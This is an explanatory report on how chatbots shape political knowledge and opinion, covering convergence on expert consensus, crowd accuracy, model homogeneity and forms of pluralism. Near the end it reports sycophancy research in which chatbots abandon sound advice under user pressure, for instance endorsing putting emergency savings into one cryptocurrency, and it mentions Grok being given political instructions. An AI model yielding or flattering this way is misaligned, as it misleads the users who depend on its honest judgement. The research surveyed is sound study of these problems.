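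People can still learn from a chatbot without changing their political positions. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that, in experiments in Britain, participants who researched political topics with Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral gained about as much knowledge as those who used an ordinary internet search.

The American experiment is strong evidence that a few minutes of ordinary conversation does not move users towards a chatbot's measured ideology. It is weaker evidence against depolarisation. Participants could only support or oppose each proposal, so someone who went from strong to mild opposition would have given the same answer. The main comparison was also between liberal and conservative models, so it would have found no difference if both had made their users more moderate by the same amount.

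## Is convergence on consensus a good aim?

On factual questions, it is good for chatbots to converge on what experts agree on, as long as people keep other ways of finding out when the experts are wrong. Consensus is a poorer guide to questions of value, because experts have no special authority over those and the other groups whose views might count as the consensus often disagree with one another.

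### Whose consensus?

A chatbot could follow the experts, the median voter, the majority of the people who rate its answers, or the average of its training text. These can differ, for example on the proposed 5% cap on rent increases. The proposal raises a factual question, whether a cap would make middle-income people substantially better off over ten years, and a value question, whether Massachusetts should adopt one.

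| Whose view | Would a cap make middle-income people much better off? | Should Massachusetts adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | No (74% of economists disagreed and 2% agreed, about a similar national plan) | No expert answer, since economics can't settle whose interests should come first |
| Median voter | Perhaps yes, since most voters support the cap | Yes (56% to 26%) |
| Majority of raters | Whichever answer sounds more convincing or familiar | A neutral answer, if the raters are evenly divided |
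| Average of the text | A mixture of tenants' and landlords' claims | Perhaps a slight lean towards yes, if writing about rent leans the same way as other political writing |

The economists' answer to the factual question and the voters' answer to the value question come from surveys. The other entries are guesses based on how raters generally behave and what training text generally contains.

The economists are the best authority on the factual question because they have studied the effects of rent control. On the value question, a majority of voters has a good claim to decide the law. That gives Massachusetts a reason to adopt the cap, but it doesn't give a chatbot a reason to tell an undecided voter to support it. If chatbots did that, later polls would partly measure the chatbots' influence.

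The earlier example of preference tuning showed that a neutral answer can win most comparisons even when every rater would rather read an answer from their own side. Majority support is therefore weaker evidence of what raters want than it seems.

The average of the training text is not neutral either. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, a review of research in several fields, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that models drift towards the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and advantaged populations because those groups are overrepresented in the training text. When asked for opinions, models tend to reproduce mainstream views typical of liberal, well-educated Western men. Sourati and colleagues warn that this creates an illusion of consensus, in which one group's outlook looks like everyone's.

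### The case for convergence

The philosopher Dan Williams made the case for convergence in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026). He argues that social media took influence from experts and editors and gave it to popular beliefs they had kept out, including conspiracy theories and quack science. He calls chatbots a "technocratising" force because they give some of that influence back to the experts.

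Williams thinks chatbots will do this partly because companies hope to make huge profits by offering everyone expert-level intelligence, and a partisan or misleading product would undermine that. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as adding that dangerous or plainly false answers also expose companies to legal and reputational risks.

He also expects chatbots to be more persuasive than human experts. They can address each person's doubts without getting tired, and Hvylya reports that he thinks they avoid the condescension that makes people resist correction. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) adds that most of these conversations are private, so users can admit a mistake without losing face.

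In *Pro-social media*, Dylan Matthews distinguishes between media that make people's pictures of reality diverge and media that make them converge. The printing press caused divergence in sixteenth-century Europe by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare texts that contradicted each other. American television news made people's pictures of reality more alike. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the televisions in use at dinnertime showed one of three network newscasts, which all relied on similar official sources.

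Matthews expects chatbots to resemble television in this respect, because companies train them on similar text and each chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it context. His main example is the death of Renée Good, whom an immigration officer shot in Minneapolis in January 2026. Elon Musk claimed she had tried to run people over, but his own chatbot, Grok, told users who asked that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

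Vox describes a study of more than 1.6 million fact-check requests that X users made to Grok or Perplexity. The two chatbots agreed in most cases and strongly disagreed in only a small fraction. Grok, when accessed through its developer interface, agreed with professional fact-checkers about as often as they agreed with one another. The answers also nudged users towards the chatbots' conclusions.

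The comparison with fact-checkers is the most useful of these results because two chatbots trained on similar text could agree and both be wrong. But the good result came from the developer interface, not from the replies that people read on X.

#### Williams's and Matthews's own doubts

Neither writer is very confident. According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own experience with chatbots. He expects chatbots to matter only at the margin. He thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably reduce right-wing populism much more than any change in where people get their information.

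Williams also accepts that experts are often biased and wrong. According to Hvylya, he compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which specialists would assemble the facts and explain them to citizens and officials. Williams believes that chatbots have made something like this possible, but that they share the plan's weakness of relying on experts to be right and to serve the public.

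Matthews worries most about sycophancy, which could give each user a different picture of reality. He suspects that severe cases involve a minority of users in very long conversations, but says he doesn't know. Research on sycophancy also suggests a more ordinary problem, since many chatbots yield to users on political subjects within a few turns.

#### Does accuracy pay?

The commercial argument is weaker than it looks. Vox argues that a company can't easily add political bias to a model without making it less useful at work. In 2025, xAI got around this by giving the public version of Grok political instructions and selling businesses a version without them. A law firm that pays for accuracy may therefore get it even if the public version is biased.

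In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel expect advertising to change what companies reward. OpenAI began showing ads to ChatGPT's free users in early 2026, and within six weeks its annualized ad revenue exceeded $100 million. The company says ads don't influence the answers. Brady and Finkel reply that the danger is the pressure to keep people talking, which favours flattery over correction. They also point out that the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories had been set up to challenge them.

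This is an argument by analogy with social media, not evidence that advertising has already changed any chatbot's politics. But it shows that Williams's prediction depends on how companies make their money. They have more reason to value accuracy if most of their revenue comes from professional work than if it comes from attention.

Even accurate chatbots might not strengthen individual experts. Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to reduce experts' "intellectual market power". He recalls Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and often cited his status as a scientist when questioned. Page and Williams may both be right, because a chatbot that reports what most specialists think makes it harder for any one of them to win an argument by authority.

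### When everyone asks the same adviser

The most serious objection on factual questions is that shared advice produces shared mistakes. Suppose 101 judges vote on a two-answer question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *k* are right is C(101, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(101 − *k*), where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives the chance that the majority is right, which is about 98%.

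The majority does so well because the judges make different mistakes, which mostly cancel out. If all 101 follow one adviser who is right 60% of the time, they all make the same mistakes and the majority is right only 60% of the time. The table shows what happens when some follow the adviser and the rest judge for themselves.

| Judges who follow the adviser | Majority right, if the adviser is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if the adviser is right 90% of the time |
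|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 11 | 91% | 98% |
| 21 | 71% | 93% |
| 31 | 61% | 90% |
| 101 | 60% | 90% |

Most of the benefit of independent judgement disappears when only a fifth of the judges follow the weaker adviser. Those 20 judges vote as a block, so when the adviser is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 must be right to outvote them, and on average only 48 will be.

A judge who follows the better adviser is right 90% of the time instead of 60%, so each judge has good reason to follow it. But if they all do, the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%, and the group is worse off even though each judge chose sensibly.

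The example exaggerates the harm chatbots could do, because real people read the same newspapers and copy their friends, so they are never fully independent. Independence also doesn't always help. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and everyone would do better to follow even the weaker adviser. The objection is therefore strongest where ordinary people know things that the experts have missed, and weak where most people are misinformed.

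#### Minority views and old opinions

A consensus can also exclude views that later turn out to be right. Matthews, who partly admires the television era, gives an example from it. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, broadcasters could say the same things without trouble. A chatbot built to reflect the respectable opinion of 1961 would have treated Smith's position as one side of a controversy at best.

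Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study how AI could hold values in place. In the model, each person has a personal assistant that learns their values and, by acting on them, pulls the person back towards them. Meanwhile, the values that suit society's conditions change. Leaving out friends and random changes, the equations are:

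change in *V* = *α*(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*)

change in *M* = *λ*(*V* − *M*)

*V* is the person's values, *M* is the assistant's estimate of them, and *E* is the values that suit current conditions. *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls on the person's values, *w* is how fast the person learns from experience, and *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its estimate.

If *E* moves at a steady speed *v*, the person and the assistant eventually move at that speed too, but some way behind. For *M* to move at speed *v*, the gap between *V* and *M* must be *v*/*λ*. Putting this into the first equation gives:

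distance between the person and current conditions = (*v*/*w*) × (1 + *α*/*λ*)

Without the assistant, the distance would be *v*/*w*. With *α* at 0.2 and *λ* at 0.05, it is five times as large. If the assistant never updated, *λ* would be 0 and the distance would keep growing.

A default that all users share could have a similar effect if it reflected the opinions in old training text. But developers retrain their models often, and the equations assume that the assistant influences its user. Tomašev and colleagues support that assumption with a randomised experiment in which people's views on policy shifted after they wrote with an opinionated language model. In the American experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, chatbots that behaved naturally had no detectable effect, so a hedged default may do much less to keep people's opinions from changing than the equations suggest.

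#### Who sets the default

Convergence also gives power to whoever decides what the chatbots converge on. Roper objects that, in Williams's argument, the owners of AI models replace the owners of newspapers and broadcasters, and have even less interest in holding the powerful to account. In the worst case that Vox considers, an authoritarian government makes all the main chatbots repeat its account of events.

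Chinese state media in training text and xAI's political instructions to Grok are smaller examples of the same power. Users could notice Grok's shift partly because other chatbots answered differently. If every chatbot converged on the same view, an error or deliberate slant would be harder to spot.

### Are the models all alike?

Using several chatbots protects people from shared mistakes only if the chatbots make different mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots give strikingly similar answers. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests, such as for slogans or ideas, from real conversations with GPT-4 and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. Each model answered every request 50 times.

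To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum score. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, and models from DeepSeek and OpenAI used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

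These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers should be. Jiang and colleagues mention that randomly paired answers from their whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most such pairs respond to different requests, and two slogans for a phone case will be more alike than a slogan and a poem about autumn.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored that high two to three times as often, so the models do seem to repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

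They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had reported two main clusters of answers, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues gave a similar request to 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river and 13.6% to a weaver. In a set of answers from 43 of the original study's models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%.

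This correction hardly makes the models look more original, since one image dominates instead of two. But time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Neither study collected answers from people, who may well also compare time to a river very often.

The requests were mostly creative or practical, so the scores don't measure political agreement. They do suggest that asking a second chatbot is less useful than asking a second person who relies on different sources. Better evidence of political agreement is that chat models from different companies lean in similar directions on surveys, though Grok shows that a company can choose to depart from the pattern.

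### Are people becoming more alike?

Similar chatbots don't necessarily make people similar. If a hundred people ask for a metaphor and eighty of them get a river, no variety is lost if they all go on to write something else. Chatbots that are very different from one another could also make people more alike if nearly everyone used the same one.

The clearest evidence of a change among people is in their writing. Sourati and colleagues describe research in which language models polished Reddit posts, news articles, scientific abstracts and personal essays. The polished texts became more similar in complexity, and the author's political affiliation, personality, gender and age became harder to predict from them. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) cites other work that links RLHF to greater similarity among texts that people write with a model.

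People can write similar prose and still hold different opinions, though. A liberal and a conservative who both ask a chatbot to tidy up a letter about rent caps may end up with the same sentence structure and opposite conclusions. Sourati and colleagues also cite studies in which models wrote college admission essays on their own. The essays were very alike, but this doesn't show that applicants are alike, only that a model's outputs are.

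Sourati and colleagues are more concerned about the long run. People pick up phrases and arguments that are common in chatbot output and use them in their own writing, which then becomes training text for the next models. The researchers accept that some standardisation is useful, because people need common ground to coordinate and a standard style can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. But they worry that people will lose ways of reasoning as well as ways of writing.

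The evidence on whether chatbots change people's opinions is mixed. In the fact-checking study that Vox describes, users moved towards the chatbots' conclusions about particular claims. In the American experiment, ordinary conversations about policy had no detectable effect. People's greater readiness to defer to chatbots on facts than on values could explain this difference, but the two studies also differ in many other ways. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will go on consuming little political news and large-scale, lasting changes in public opinion are difficult to produce.

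### Three alternatives to a single consensus

Sorensen and colleagues (2024), whose scheme Vishwarupe and colleagues summarise, distinguish three forms of pluralism that a developer could aim for instead of giving every user the same view. Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views. Steerable pluralism means adopting a particular view on request. Distributional pluralism means giving each view as often as it occurs in some population. Developers can train models for each form, but each has its own problems.

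#### Showing the range of reasonable views

An Overton-pluralist chatbot asked about rent caps would set out the case for protecting current tenants, the case for building more homes, and perhaps several others. Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and that decision can hide a political judgement. Presenting a range of views can also mislead users on questions of fact, as with the 9/11 theories.

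Models may also be poor at telling views apart. Nie and colleagues built a test from 762 arguments for and against positions on 100 controversial topics. They had GPT-4o rewrite each argument in five ways, in the style of real Reddit comments. In one task, a model has to count the distinct opinions in a paragraph that mixes several arguments. Leading models tended to count too many. They also misread passages in which a writer concedes a point before disagreeing.

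A chatbot with this weakness could list five perspectives on rent caps when it had only three, two of them repeated in different words. Users would see a wide debate, and the chatbot might score higher on the developer's automated test as a result.

#### Adopting a view on request

Steerable pluralism lets the user choose the viewpoint, such as a free-market case against rent caps or a tenants' case for them. The results can be crude when the user asks for the view of a type of person. Sourati and colleagues cite a model's response when asked what a person with impaired vision thinks about immigration. The model began its answer by writing that it might not be able to "visually observe" the border, as if impaired vision were the main influence on the person's politics.

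Another risk is that companies will tailor chatbots' answers to users' beliefs without being asked. Scientific American's *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show* describes "personalized alignment", in which a model learns a user's values, tastes and knowledge and repackages information to suit them. The article warns that this would further damage people's ability to make sense of the world together. This objection applies when a chatbot infers what a user believes and tailors its answers to that by default, but not when the user asks for the other side's best argument.

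#### Matching a population

Distributional pluralism avoids giving everyone the majority's view. If 56% of people support a rent cap, the chatbot supports it in 56% of its answers. But the developer must choose which population to match, and answers that match Massachusetts may not match Texas or Kenya. The idea makes little sense for factual questions, because a chatbot that matched public belief would tell some users false things.

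A deeper problem, raised by Vishwarupe and colleagues, is that a chatbot can match a population perfectly on average while agreeing with every individual user. The table shows this for the Massachusetts poll, with the 18% who neither supported nor opposed the cap again counted as neutral.

| Chatbot | All answers together: support, neutral, oppose | Users who get a view different from their own |
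|---|---|---|
| Agrees with each user | 56%, 18%, 26% | 0% |
| Picks a view at random in the poll's proportions | 56%, 18%, 26% | 59% |
| Always supports the cap | 100%, 0%, 0% | 44% |

The first two chatbots would get the same perfect score on a test that measured only the average. But users of the first never see a view they don't already hold, and the one-sided chatbot in the last row would expose more people to disagreement.

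Vishwarupe and colleagues' test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o used 198 short conversations in which a user asks for guidance, then insists on their own view without giving a new reason. In their example, a user plans to put all their emergency savings into one cryptocurrency. The chatbot advises against it, the user says they have done their research, and the chatbot then endorses the plan.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73% of the conversations. The human coders judged that it had a principled reason for only 18% of its revisions and had simply given in for 49%. GPT-4o, tested on 100 of the conversations, moved towards the user's view in 81% of them. The coders judged that it had a principled reason for 11% of its revisions and had given in for 62%.

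The figures probably overstate how often the chatbots gave in. The coders had to quote the chatbot's words to support a verdict of "principled", and they chose "capitulation" whenever the reason was unclear. The paper calls its capitulation figures a lower bound, but these rules would push them up. The conversations were also designed to apply pressure, so they don't show how often chatbots give in during ordinary use.

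Both chatbots did best on disputed questions that evidence could settle, where they sometimes held firm, and worst on personal and professional dilemmas that depended on values. Just holding firm would not have helped them on the dilemmas, because the scoring also required the chatbot to acknowledge the limits of its view and name the opposing one.
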